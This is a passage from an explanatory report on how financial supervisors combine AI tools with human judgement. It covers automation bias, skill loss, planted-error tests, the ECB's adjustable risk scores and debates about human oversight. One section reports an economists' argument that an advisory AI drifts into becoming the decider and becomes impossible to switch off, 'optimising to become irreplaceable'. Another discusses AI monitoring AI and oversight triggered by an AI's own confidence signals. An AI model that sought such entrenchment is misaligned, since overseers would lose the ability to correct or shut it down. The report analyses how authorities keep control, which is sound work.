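| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weak tool in the first row makes the analyst's estimate worse, because it adds too little new information to make up for the double counting. In the second row, the pair beats both the analyst and the tool. In the third, the analyst still gains from the tool, but the tool alone does better than the pair, because the analyst pulls the tool's estimate back towards evidence it already includes. Complementarity therefore requires a tool that is strong enough to help the analyst but not so strong that it does better alone, which here means a precision between 0.67 and 1.11.

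The range depends on the overlap. A tool helps an analyst who ignores the overlap only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

When λ is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a weak tool helps. As λ rises, the range for complementarity shrinks, and with these values it disappears at λ = 3/4. Beyond that point, the authority should use whichever of the two is more accurate instead of combining them.

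Upgrading the tool does not solve the problem. The paper argues that a more capable AI usually extracts more from the same information, so λ stays roughly constant while τ_A rises, until the tool alone outperforms the pair. Overlap falls if the AI gets data that people lack, or if people spend their time on information the AI cannot access. The paper also recommends training AI to predict what people miss. For a bank supervisor, this could mean training a tool on the errors in examiners' past ratings.

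The theory assumes that the analyst knows exactly how accurate the tool is and is wrong only about the overlap. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which could cancel some of the double counting. The size of λ for examiners and their tools is not known, but it is probably high for desk analysts, who read the same quarterly returns as the tool, and lower for examiners on the bank's premises.

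The quiz teams also trusted agreement too much. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5% of its chances to correct it. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Two tools with similar training can therefore be more persuasive than a single tool, even when their agreement adds little information.

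### When errors are rare

In the earlier example of 5,000 firms, 99.8% of the firms that the tool leaves unflagged are sound, but only one in seven of its alarms is correct. Analysts who use it for a few months will learn that they can nearly always trust it when it doesn't flag a firm, and can usually ignore it when it does. These habits save time, but they also lead analysts to overlook the problems that the tool misses and dismiss its correct alarms. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason why people stop using an aid.

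People may also look at less of the material when software marks parts of it for them. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) mentions a study of colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked possible polyps (growths that can turn into cancer). Looking at less is efficient, but it is dangerous if the software misses a polyp. An examiner who reads only the paragraphs that a tool highlights in a bank's board minutes runs the same risk.

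People do not always accept AI output passively. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in ordinary hospital work. It found that radiologists exercised active judgement, and that their patterns of agreement with the AI changed over time and differed from one radiologist to another.

### Losing the skill to check

Zhou reviews the best-known evidence of skill loss, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish endoscopy centres. The centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

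A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped. The trial counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
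|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after exposure were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate, 0.69, lies outside that interval. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but they had no lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their result is less certain.

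Zhou points out that the Polish study was observational, that the earlier and later groups of patients differed, and that it did not report how long doctors spent looking. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That difference should have raised detection, which makes the fall harder to dismiss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study, and adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

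Supervisors might lose skill more slowly or more quickly than endoscopists, but the loss would be much harder to notice. An endoscopist does hundreds of procedures with countable results, whereas a lead examiner may conduct only a handful of examinations. A new analyst who has always started from a machine-written summary may also never learn to assess a bank from its raw files, and a before-and-after comparison would not detect that. Seethamraju and Hecimovic report that audit firms try to address such risks by controlling deployment, making the tool visible, and training early-career auditors. Their study describes the firms' plans but does not measure whether they preserve skill.

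### Deciding before seeing the output

Changing the order of work has better support than encouraging greater effort. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that people over-rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. In the radiologists' experiment, payments for accuracy made no significant difference.

This remedy can harden a wrong first opinion, and in most of Campagner and colleagues' studies, clinicians already kept their first opinions too often. In one part of the radiologists' experiment, participants judged each case before they saw the AI's probabilities. The researchers found no evidence that this order affected the quality of their diagnoses.

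It is still worth having analysts record their own judgement before they see the tool's output, if only because the authority cannot otherwise tell whether the tool improved that judgement or made it worse. The practice best suits teams that accept too much of the tool's advice. A team that already rejects good advice needs a different remedy, such as a rule that analysts must name the evidence behind each override.

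### Showing uncertainty and explanations

A tool could also show its confidence in each output, but seeing the AI's probabilities was not enough for the radiologists. They did better when the AI put the chance of a condition close to zero and worse when its probability was in the middle. They should have relied on their own reading when the AI was uncertain, but its output still influenced them. A language model's stated confidence can be even less useful, as Xu and colleagues found for GPT-5-mini.

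One alternative is to withhold uncertain outputs and let the analyst decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases in their experiment should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have called for a clear separation of the two roles (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2025). Separation prevents radiologists from combining the AI's information with their own incorrectly, but neither side can then correct the other's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues also calculate that if radiologists learned to combine the information correctly, it would be best to send them many more cases with AI.

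Explanations help less than their popularity suggests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Teams did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether shown one after another or all together. Explanations also had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust.

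One reason people miss AI errors may be that they judge explanations by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the features people trusted in an explanation differed from those that predicted a correct answer. A fluent paragraph about the property lender's "robust provisioning" may reassure an analyst without giving any reason to believe it.

But *Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. An analyst can check an explanation such as "Overdue loans rose from 2% to 5% while provisions stayed flat" in a minute by looking up the figures, but would need an examination to check "The bank is risky because of weak governance."

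### Links to source passages

The same finding is the main argument for linking each claim to its source. If a summary of a 200-page report contains 30 claims and finding the passage behind each one takes ten minutes, a full check takes five hours, and few analysts will do it. If links cut each search to one minute, the full check takes half an hour.

Links don't show what a summary left out or whether a calculated ratio is right. They may also make a summary look checked when nobody has opened them, which would repeat the problem with explanations in a new form. An authority could test for this by recording how often analysts open the links and occasionally attaching a wrong one.

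### Planting errors

An authority can keep analysts alert, and measure how alert they are, by inserting known errors into the outputs they review. If 1% of a tool's outputs are wrong, an analyst who reviews 500 of them encounters only five errors, too few to maintain the habit of checking or to show who is good at finding them. Inserting 20 known errors raises the total to 25.

Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If a team catches 70% of the planted errors and finds seven real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, of which three remain. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Deleting a condition (such as "as long as office prices stop falling") imitates how summaries fail better than altering a digit, which is easy to find.

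A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. An analyst who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate from 46% to 88%, at the 95% confidence level. For a team that catches 140 of 200, the range is about 63% to 76%, which is narrow enough to show whether a change in working practice has helped.

The test must also include surprising outputs that are correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that researchers have to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone, because otherwise an analyst who rejected everything would get full marks. The authority has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the output, since a false figure in a letter to a bank would do more damage than the test could prevent.

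### Asking someone to argue against the output

The closest evidence on using an opposing reader comes from auditing. According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, believing that a data tool was sophisticated could bias auditors' judgement. The effect disappeared when a superior voiced concern that auditors had paid too little attention to signs of misstatement. A colleague's challenge might help an examiner in the same way, but the experiment tested a general warning from a superior, not a second reader arguing an opposing case.

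A reader whose job is to object will object to correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so an objection alone doesn't show that an output is wrong. It is useful when the reader supports it with evidence. "The stress test assumes that deposits leave only after the first month" gives the analyst something to check, while "liquidity may be worse than it looks" does not. At Silicon Valley Bank, such a specific objection would have challenged the assumption that mattered. The authority should count how many objections turn out to be right, and how many make analysts abandon a sound judgement.

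The opposing reader also needs to work from different information than the first analyst, or agreement between the two will add little. An AI could fill this role cheaply, but Byun and Wilder had little success with prompts asking an AI to do so.

### Practising without the tool

The Polish results count against relying only on regular work without the tool to prevent skill loss. The doctors kept doing colonoscopies without the software on some days, yet their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the fall was real, alternating was not enough to prevent it. But the Norwegian results suggest that it was not real, in which case there may have been little skill loss to prevent, at least over the months that both studies covered.

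Practice may work better with feedback. Zhou's endoscopy unit monitors each doctor's detection rate and takes steps to improve performance when the rate is low. An authority could have analysts assess old loan files with the tool switched off, tell them afterwards which borrowers stopped paying, and repeat the exercise each year with different files.

Even if this did not preserve skill, it would show whether skill was falling. An authority would need roughly 800 to 1,000 judgements in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of six percentage points, the size of the Polish one. With 40 analysts, that is 20 to 25 files each per period.

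## How do supervisory authorities organise the joint work?

The European Central Bank (ECB) uses software and human judgement together on a large scale and has published much of its method. At the end of 2024 it directly supervised 114 banking groups, which held almost 82% of the participating countries' banking assets (Bobeică and Oprică, *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, ECB working paper, May 2026). Each group has a Joint Supervisory Team of ECB staff and national supervisors.

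These teams use AI tools to search, translate and summarise documents, and a simpler program to produce risk scores by comparing each bank's figures with fixed thresholds. The ECB's clearest procedure for settling disagreements between staff and software applies to these scores, which are produced without AI.

### The ECB's AI tools

*Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025) describes the main tools. Pedro Machado, who represents the ECB on its Supervisory Board, gave this speech in Lisbon in October 2025.

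| Tool | What it produces | What supervisors use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Agora | A shared store of supervisory data | Combining datasets without copying figures between systems |
| Athena | Search results and summaries from millions of pages, with visible sources | Finding guidance and information about banks |
| Heimdall | Translated questionnaires with relevant passages highlighted | Judging whether a bank's proposed managers are suitable |
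| Medusa | Searches, reports and statistics on supervisory findings | Working on findings and the measures that follow |
| Delphi | A dashboard of market indicators and social media information | Spotting new risks at each bank |
| Navi | Diagrams of ownership and funding links | Tracing risk through a banking group |

Other parts were still plans in October 2025. Machado said that supervisors would "soon" be able to question Agora in plain English, and that the ECB was building a "cockpit" to bring data, documents and AI assistants together. Finadium's *ECB's McCaul announces "suptech cockpit" for real-time bank supervision using AI* quotes an earlier description of the cockpit by Elizabeth McCaul, then also at the ECB, which included automatic alerts and a layout each supervisor could customise.

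Supervisors can have a tool for years before it changes their daily work. Heimdall and Medusa were already available when an outside expert group reviewed the ECB's methods, but the group found that most teams still extracted and analysed data by hand (ECB, 2023). Machado says that supervisors across Europe now use the shared tools, but gives no usage figures.

The ECB requires an internal operational risk assessment for every AI project, even a prototype. Machado does not say whether the assessment must test a tool's accuracy. Staff build the prototypes in the Virtual Lab, an online workspace where supervisors and data scientists work together. Once a tool is in use, people remain responsible for judging any important output that affects a bank, and they should be able to reach the supporting evidence in one click. The speech does not describe how supervisors record a tool's errors or report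 them to its developers.

In the speech, Machado considers better analysis a larger benefit than saved time, because supervisors can read more and connect more sources. Machado also suggests that AI makes supervision more consistent, since the same question about the same data is likely to get a similar answer. But errors can be just as consistent, so if Heimdall regularly fails to highlight a certain kind of conflict of interest, every team that reads only the highlighted passages will miss it. The ECB could check for this by having assessors read a random sample of questionnaires in full.

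Machado also warns about "AI talking to AI", when a bank uses AI to write its documents and the supervisor uses AI to review them. Machado recommends sampling raw data, comparing the bank's account with independent indicators and questioning anything that looks too neat. A supervisor of the property lender from the earlier examples could check its fluent account of thriving developers against the number of flats those developers had sold.

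### Scores that staff can adjust within limits

The ECB reviews banks annually through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). Teams score each bank's business model, governance, capital and liquidity from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), with pluses and minuses for 2 and 3. The results influence how much capital the bank must hold and how closely the ECB watches it.

The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, the team gathers data and decides which risks matter. In the second, software compares selected indicators with fixed thresholds and produces an automatic score. The ECB regularly tests the indicators and thresholds against later data. In the third, the team studies the bank in depth and can raise or lower the automatic score within a set range, but must document its reasons. The ECB calls this "constrained judgement".

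The 2025 methodology refers to a "pre-defined range". Bobeică and Oprică, citing a 2015 ECB document, say the limits allow a team to improve the score by one grade or worsen it by two on a four-grade scale. The ECB has since introduced the pluses and minuses, so the current limits may be different.

The ECB's *Credit risk SREP methodology* (2024) describes what the software measures and what people assess. The automatic credit score reflects bad loans, healthy loans with early signs of distress, provisions for losses, and concentration in single borrowers or sectors. If the property lender keeps extending loans to struggling developers, fewer of those loans will be counted as bad, and the score will look better than it should.

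The team can correct this in the third phase. It looks for repeated extensions, checks how accurately and how often the lender values its collateral, and considers whether the lender classifies doubtful loans cautiously enough. It also judges the lender's credit controls, which have no automatic score.

### What a cap gains and loses

An invented example shows how the 2015 limits affect accuracy. Suppose five teams independently assess the same bank's credit risk. The table shows the scores they would choose without the limits and the nearest scores the limits allow. The total error is the sum of the differences between each of the five scores and the bank's true risk, ignoring whether a score is too high or too low.

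| Automatic score | True risk | Free choice | With limits | Total error, free choice | Total error, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 5 |

In the first row, the automatic score is right, and the cap helps by stopping one far too lenient team from giving a risky bank the best possible score. In the last row, the automatic score is badly wrong, and the cap makes all five teams give the same wrong score. A reviewer who checked only whether the teams agreed would consider this the best result in the table.

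The second row could describe the property lender. Its concentration in property counts against it, so it is unlikely to get an automatic score of 1. If it gets a 2, the limits still allow the team to move it all the way to 4, so the result depends on whether the team discovers the extended loans.

The limits restrict leniency more than severity. Of the 16 possible pairs of automatic and final scores, they rule out three improvements (from 3 to 1, from 4 to 2 and from 4 to 1) and one deterioration (from 1 to 4). This asymmetry makes sense if missed cases do more harm than false alarms, but ruling out the move from 1 to 4 could matter a great deal, because a bank that falsifies its loan records may report excellent figures and get an automatic score of 1 when it deserves a 4.

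The team may still be able to get around the cap. Under the 2025 methodology, the team combines the risk score with the score for the bank's controls. If the controls are inadequate, the team can make the combined score worse than the risk score, so the bank with falsified records could still receive a 4. This flexibility also weakens the cap's effect on consistency, because teams use judgement at several stages and small adjustments can add up.

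A formal exception would be easier to monitor. The ECB already allows one when it sets Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital it expects a bank to hold against a downturn. Stress test results place each bank in a range, and supervisors can choose a figure outside it in exceptional cases. An authority could allow similar exceptions for scores if a second team agreed and both teams recorded their evidence.

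### How teams use their judgement

Bobeică and Oprică studied how teams adjust the overall score, using data from 2016 to 2024. The automatic overall score is the simple average of the four element scores. Because the ECB keeps both this average and the final score, the researchers could see each adjustment directly. The US paper *Noisy Experts?* had to estimate the starting point.

On average, changes in judgement accounted for 41% of the change in a bank's overall score when it improved and 47% when it worsened. These figures exclude 2020, when the ECB simplified its review because of the pandemic. They also cover only the final adjustment, so judgement plays a larger part in the scores as a whole.

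As Buch reported, most adjustments made the overall score more stable. The table shows the estimated effect of one element worsening by a full grade while the other factors in the analysis stay the same.

| Element that worsens by one grade | Change in the automatic score | Typical adjustment by the team | Change in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Governance | +0.25 | −0.08 | +0.17 |
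| Capital | +0.25 | −0.09 | +0.16 |
| Liquidity | +0.25 | −0.18 | +0.07 |

Teams offset changes in liquidity the most. This may be reasonable if liquidity scores often move for unimportant reasons, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors made their worst misjudgement about liquidity. The ECB could check whether the worsening liquidity scores that its teams discounted were early signs of trouble. Teams amplified changes in credit risk, typically adding 0.11 to the overall score when it worsened by one grade, on top of its effect through the capital element.

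Rounding may explain part of the pattern. The study ignores pluses and minuses, so a final score that drops from 2 to 2− counts as unchanged even if the average of the element scores has changed.

The factors that Bobeică and Oprică measured explain only about a fifth of the variation in year-to-year changes in adjustments. The rest is specific to each bank and may reflect useful soft information or inconsistency between teams. The researchers see this as a reason for independent reviewers to check the scores. Their study describes how supervisors use judgement but does not measure how often the adjustments prove right.

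The Banque de France (2025) reports that the average overall score improved from 2.6 to 2.5 in the 2025 review and that scores clustered more towards the middle. Some people the expert group consulted in 2023 had already complained that scores cluster around 2 and 3 and rarely change. The group did not fully endorse this criticism but suggested that slow-moving indicators could partly explain the pattern. The clustering could also mean that banks have become more alike. If teams are instead giving similar scores to banks that differ, the scores become less useful for deciding which banks need attention.

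### Who checks the scores, and when

Before the ECB finalises its scores, staff outside the teams compare them across similar banks. The ECB's expert group describes this check as part of a "second line of defence". The comparison can reveal a team that is unusually strict or lenient, but not a mistake that every team makes.

Reviewers can also spend their time on the wrong questions. In 2023, more than two-thirds of their findings concerned how teams had divided each bank's additional capital requirement among risks. The ECB neither published this breakdown nor gave it to the banks, and the expert group thought its inconsistencies mattered little in practice. Starting with the 2026 review, the ECB is using a new method for the capital requirement, so this may have changed.

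The ECB's central information system stores each team's assessment, its chosen scores and the supporting documents. In 2023, though, staff still had to copy banks' progress on past findings into it by hand. The expert group recommended keeping all findings about the same risk in one place. This would make it harder for supervisors to overlook old criticism, as Silicon Valley Bank's did.

The process is also slow. The expert group found that a review could take up to 14 months. The 2025 scores relied mainly on figures from the end of 2024 and shaped requirements for 2026, although teams could consider newer information. Delay matters because ratings soon go out of date, as Cole and Gunther found.

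To save time, the ECB now assesses a core set of topics every year and the rest over several years. This lets teams study the most serious risks in more depth, but some human judgements will be older than the automatic scores beside them. If the system showed the date of the last full assessment next to each score, a team could see when a reassuring judgement was too old to justify overriding a worse automatic score.

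### Different arrangements at other authorities

Authorities differ in how freely staff can disagree with software and in what they can check afterwards. The table compares the ECB's scores with the US and German arrangements described earlier.

| | ECB: bank scores | Federal Reserve: planning examinations of Silicon Valley Bank | BaFin: market surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software produces | An automatic score | Recommended hours of work | Alerts about suspicious trading |
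| Who decides | The bank's team, followed by reviewers | Examiners | Analysts |
| If staff disagree | They adjust the score within limits and give reasons | They can spend more time than recommended | They can drop the case |
| What can be checked later | Both scores and the reasons | Recommended and actual hours | Cases closed or referred for possible prosecution or fines |

The complaint about the Fed's recommended hours suggests that a number from a model can restrict staff even without a formal cap. The ECB's approach at least makes the limits explicit and requires teams to explain when they depart from them.

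Market surveillance needs looser rules, such as those of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, because analysts have to discard many alerts quickly. Writing an explanation for every dismissed alert would take time that analysts need for serious ones. Recording a short code for the reason, and giving a random sample of dismissed alerts a full second review, would take less time and still reveal analysts who dismiss too many.

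The US and euro area systems also differ in how far a bank's strengths can offset its weaknesses. The expert group notes that the Fed rates large banks on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and considers a bank "well managed" only if all three meet a minimum standard. Under the ECB's automatic average, a strong element can make up for a weak one. If a bank scores 1 for capital, 1 for liquidity, 2 for its business model and 4 for governance, its average is 2, and the team has to decide whether the weak governance deserves more weight. Under the Fed's rule, the governance score alone would prevent the bank from being considered "well managed". Because a single unfairly harsh score could have the same effect, the Fed's rule depends more on each judgement being right.

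### Scoring overrides against later outcomes

The ECB already keeps much of what it needs for a useful override log: the automatic score, the final score and the team's reasons. It does not yet compare these systematically with what happened next.

The expert group came closest to such a test in 2023, when it found no evidence that banks that later failed had received favourable scores. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because few large euro area banks have failed since the ECB began supervising them in 2014. The test also detects only weak banks that supervisors missed, so they could pass it by giving every bank a poor score.

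The authority could again get an answer sooner by looking at missed loan payments. If a team worsens the property lender's credit score from 2 to 4, the authority could count how many of the lender's existing borrowers fall behind on their payments over the next year, and compare this with the figures for other banks that had an automatic score of 2. If the lender's borrowers do clearly worse, the adjustment was probably right.

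If teams adjust the scores of 40% of the ECB's 114 banks, they will log about 46 adjustments a year. If 70% of these prove right, one year of data will probably be enough to show that the teams do better than a coin toss. If 60% prove right, the authority will need about 194 adjustments, or just over four years of data. It may need more in practice, because a team that adjusts the same bank's score every year for the same reason adds little new evidence.

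The log would be more informative if teams also recorded their own score before seeing the automatic one, so that the authority could tell whether they agreed with the automatic score or deferred to it. Teams could also record the score they would have given without the cap. If these uncapped scores usually turn out to be better than the capped ones, the authority should raise the cap. If they are usually worse, the cap is improving the scores.

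An authority should be careful about using the log to judge individuals. The expert group found that fears of legal challenges or personal liability were already making it harder for the ECB to focus on the most important risks. Staff who expect a penalty for each wrong override may stop overriding the software. Comparing the types of reason staff give for overrides is safer and probably more useful. If overrides based on visits to a bank usually prove right and those based on a general impression of its sector do not, every team can learn from that.

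### Validation, mixed teams and training

The ECB's public documents show more testing of its thresholds than of its AI tools. The ECB tests the thresholds against later data. A similar check for Athena would compare a sample of its summaries with the original documents. The people who built the tool should not test it, since they may overlook the same problems they missed during development. Each new version also needs testing, because an update that improves most summaries may make some kinds of omission more common.

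Mixed teams of supervisors and data scientists in the Virtual Lab can discover problems with a tool before other teams start using it. A supervisor knows that repeated loan extensions can hide a struggling borrower, and a data scientist may know that the model handles scanned tables badly. The ECB documents this arrangement, but Machado does not report whether jointly built tools perform better.

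Examiners' feedback is most useful once a tool is in use. The ECB collected more than 100 ideas from its staff before it chose which tools to build. These ideas helped it identify needs but not errors. BaFin went further and trained its surveillance algorithm on its own past investigations. Such an algorithm cannot learn from misconduct that nobody examined, so examiners should also report problems they find without the tool's help.

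Machado mentions training through targeted courses, groups in which developers share good practice, and test environments where staff can experiment safely. Machado sees these as protection against automation bias and loss of skill. The expert group pointed out that staff also had to spend training time learning frequent changes to the ECB's complex methodology. It recommended fewer changes so that supervisors could spend more time on modern skills. An authority could plant errors to test whether such training works.

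### Why more tools do not mean better supervision

Well-organised authorities seem to use more technology. Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities with all three strategies they examined used about 20 more suptech applications. Such strategies may help an authority fund tools and share them between departments. The relationship could also run the other way, because an authority that already has many tools has more reason to write a strategy for managing them. Large, well-funded authorities may also have both more strategies and more tools.

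The number of applications measures adoption rather than accuracy. The ECB's expert group found that different departments had built similar tools for visualising data, and that staff did not regularly update or check some of them. Each duplicate would increase the number of applications without improving judgements about banks.

More tools can even make supervision harder. Suppose an authority adds 20 tools, each of which wrongly flags 5% of sound firms. If their errors are independent, 64% of sound firms will trigger at least one false alarm. The authority would need to combine or rank the alerts before its analysts could use them, and to do that well it would need to know how often each tool had been right.

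## Who decides, and who answers, as reliance on AI grows?

Each AI tool that an authority adds takes over work its staff used to do, so the authority has to settle who decides and who answers for mistakes. Elizabeth McCaul, then on the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote that the ECB's AI tools "are not intended to replace supervisors" and should free up time for human judgement, according to PostTrade 360, a trade publication. Danielsson and Uthemann, however, expect that AI will end up making the decisions even if authorities try to limit it to giving advice.

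*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports a third view from officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation. They suggested in May 2026 that keeping someone accountable for the whole process matters more than having a person review each output. They were discussing AI at financial firms, but authorities face the same choice about their own tools.

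### How an adviser could become the decider

Danielsson and Uthemann's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An authority uses AI only for advice, and staff check what it produces.
2. The advice proves good on simple, repetitive tasks and costs much less than staff. Senior managers welcome it, and staff check it less.
3. Managers give the AI harder tasks because it did well on easy ones.
4. The authority comes to depend on analysis that its staff do not fully understand, and loses its other ways of doing the work.
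5. The AI offers a choice between one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous. Staff have no basis for proposing a third.

An official still signs the decision, but the AI has in effect made it. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that by then the authority may be unable to switch the AI off, because it performs vital functions. They write that AI, in a sense, "optimises to become irreplaceable". Even if the AI has no such aim, an authority that cuts staff because a tool is cheaper will become just as dependent.

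The two economists support the claim about trust with analogies, such as computers that land aeroplanes, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In four of the seven clinical studies described earlier, clinicians overrode a more accurate system too often. ECB supervisors also still frequently adjust their banks' overall scores, years after software began producing automatic scores. But that software compares figures with fixed thresholds, which staff can check by hand, so these adjustments are weak evidence of how supervisors would treat AI that they can't follow.

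An adviser can also gain influence without being trusted, as the examiners' complaints about the Fed's recommended hours suggest. Staff may follow a recommendation they doubt if departing from it takes effort or needs a justification.

The loss of alternatives is the most convincing part of the argument. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that the AI now does the work they used to practise on. The studies of doctors have had mixed results on how much skill people lose. Even if analysts lose no skill, an authority can still end up with too few of them.

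In the earlier example of 5,000 firms, about three analysts were enough to investigate the 288 firms that the tool flagged. Suppose the authority keeps only those three analysts and then has to switch the tool off. At two days per assessment, they could assess 330 firms a year, so assessing all 5,000 would take 15 years. Assessing every firm annually would take about 45 analysts.

### Practices that could keep the choice open

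An authority can make it harder to extend an AI tool from easy tasks to hard ones by treating each new task as a new application. In its June 2026 consultation on financial firms' use of AI, the FSB notes that firms often start with non-critical work and expand as they grow comfortable, and it describes reassessing the AI before its use expands. A tool's success at finding typing errors in quarterly returns is weak evidence that it can predict distress. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing an authority's AI on benchmark tasks and in tabletop exercises, including imaginary crises. Nobody knows the right answer to an imaginary crisis, but the exercise can still expose absurd advice.

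The FSB suggests looking into cases where people always approve an AI agent's recommendations, or override them very often, to find out whether staff have stopped checking. Neither pattern proves a problem. If analysts override a tool in 1% of cases, the tool may be excellent or the analysts may be inattentive. Planting errors to see whether analysts catch them would help show which.

To guard against a rigged choice, officials can write down at least two options of their own before they see the AI's. They can also ask a second engine, as Danielsson and Uthemann recommend, though the two economists warn that several engines may give conflicting analyses. Such disagreement is useful when staff have a week to investigate it, but much less so when they have an hour.

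A fallback can be inexpensive. An authority could keep an old statistical model, such as Cole and Gunther's seven-ratio model, running beside its AI. If the AI became unavailable, the three remaining analysts would at least know which 330 firms to assess first, and they could understand how the model reached its results. The authority would have to rehearse the switch, because a fallback that nobody has used for years may no longer work.

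Cost discourages all of these practices. Spare analysts and duplicate models look wasteful while the main tool performs well, which is also when the authority is becoming dependent on it. An authority could protect them by setting a minimum level of manual capacity in advance, such as enough analysts to assess every firm once every three years. In the example, that means about 15 people instead of three.

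### Does a person have to approve every output?

*Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework published in November by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, separates two kinds of human control. It guides examiners who assess how banks use AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence" after an executive order. The framework doesn't govern the OCC's own tools. It also doesn't create enforceable standards for banks, according to the law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

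A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or the system acts on it, such as an examiner who has to approve a tool's draft of a findings letter to the property lender. A human on the loop monitors the system while it runs and has the authority and practical ability to step in. For example, a tool might close low-risk cases by itself while an analyst watches the results and can reopen them.

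Under the framework, the right level of control depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do and how much power the bank has given the system, and less on how technically sophisticated the system is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a supervisor should worry more about a crude rule that closes cases automatically than about a powerful language model that summarises reports for analysts who also read the originals.

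The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework itself and states that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Such review is practical for one document of a few dozen pages but much harder for AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) called relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) records that firms had raised the same problem with the Bank that February. If agents took 10,000 actions a day and each check took five minutes, an organisation would need about 104 people doing nothing but checks for eight hours a day.

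For highly autonomous AI, the FSB's consultation proposes "human-in-command", in which people decide how much freedom the AI has, set its limits and manage its overall effects. The other options it lists include using AI to monitor AI and alert people to problems. Some securities regulators are already experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

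One respondent to the consultation, Shankar, objects that oversight is not independent if the AI's own signals decide when a person steps in. In one of the FSB's examples, a person intervenes when the AI reports low confidence, which misses cases where the AI is confidently wrong. An authority can choose triggers that the AI does not control, such as the size of the bank, the harm a mistake would do, or a random draw. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final FSB guidance of October 2026 asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must get human approval.

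Overall accountability also has weaknesses. An official who answers for 10,000 decisions has good reason to pay for testing and random checks, but cannot catch an error in a decision that nobody reviewed. The incentive is also weaker when errors take years to show. If a tool wrongly clears a bank that fails four years later, the responsible official may have changed jobs by then.

Supervisors can reconcile the two positions more easily than the dispute suggests. An authority takes few formal measures against any one bank, so a person can review the evidence for each, and should, because each measure can do serious harm. The large volume of decisions comes earlier, when tools sort returns, rank firms and discard alerts. An essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) proposes a similarly graded approach, with automated monitoring for checklists and documentation, continuous monitoring based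 on banks' risk reports and internal audits, and full examinations for higher risks.

This division still leaves a gap, because if automated monitoring wrongly clears the property lender, no decision about it will reach an examiner for approval. Someone therefore has to answer for the tool's threshold and for the random checks of firms it did not flag, as well as for the decisions that do reach an examiner.

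### Who answers for a mistake?

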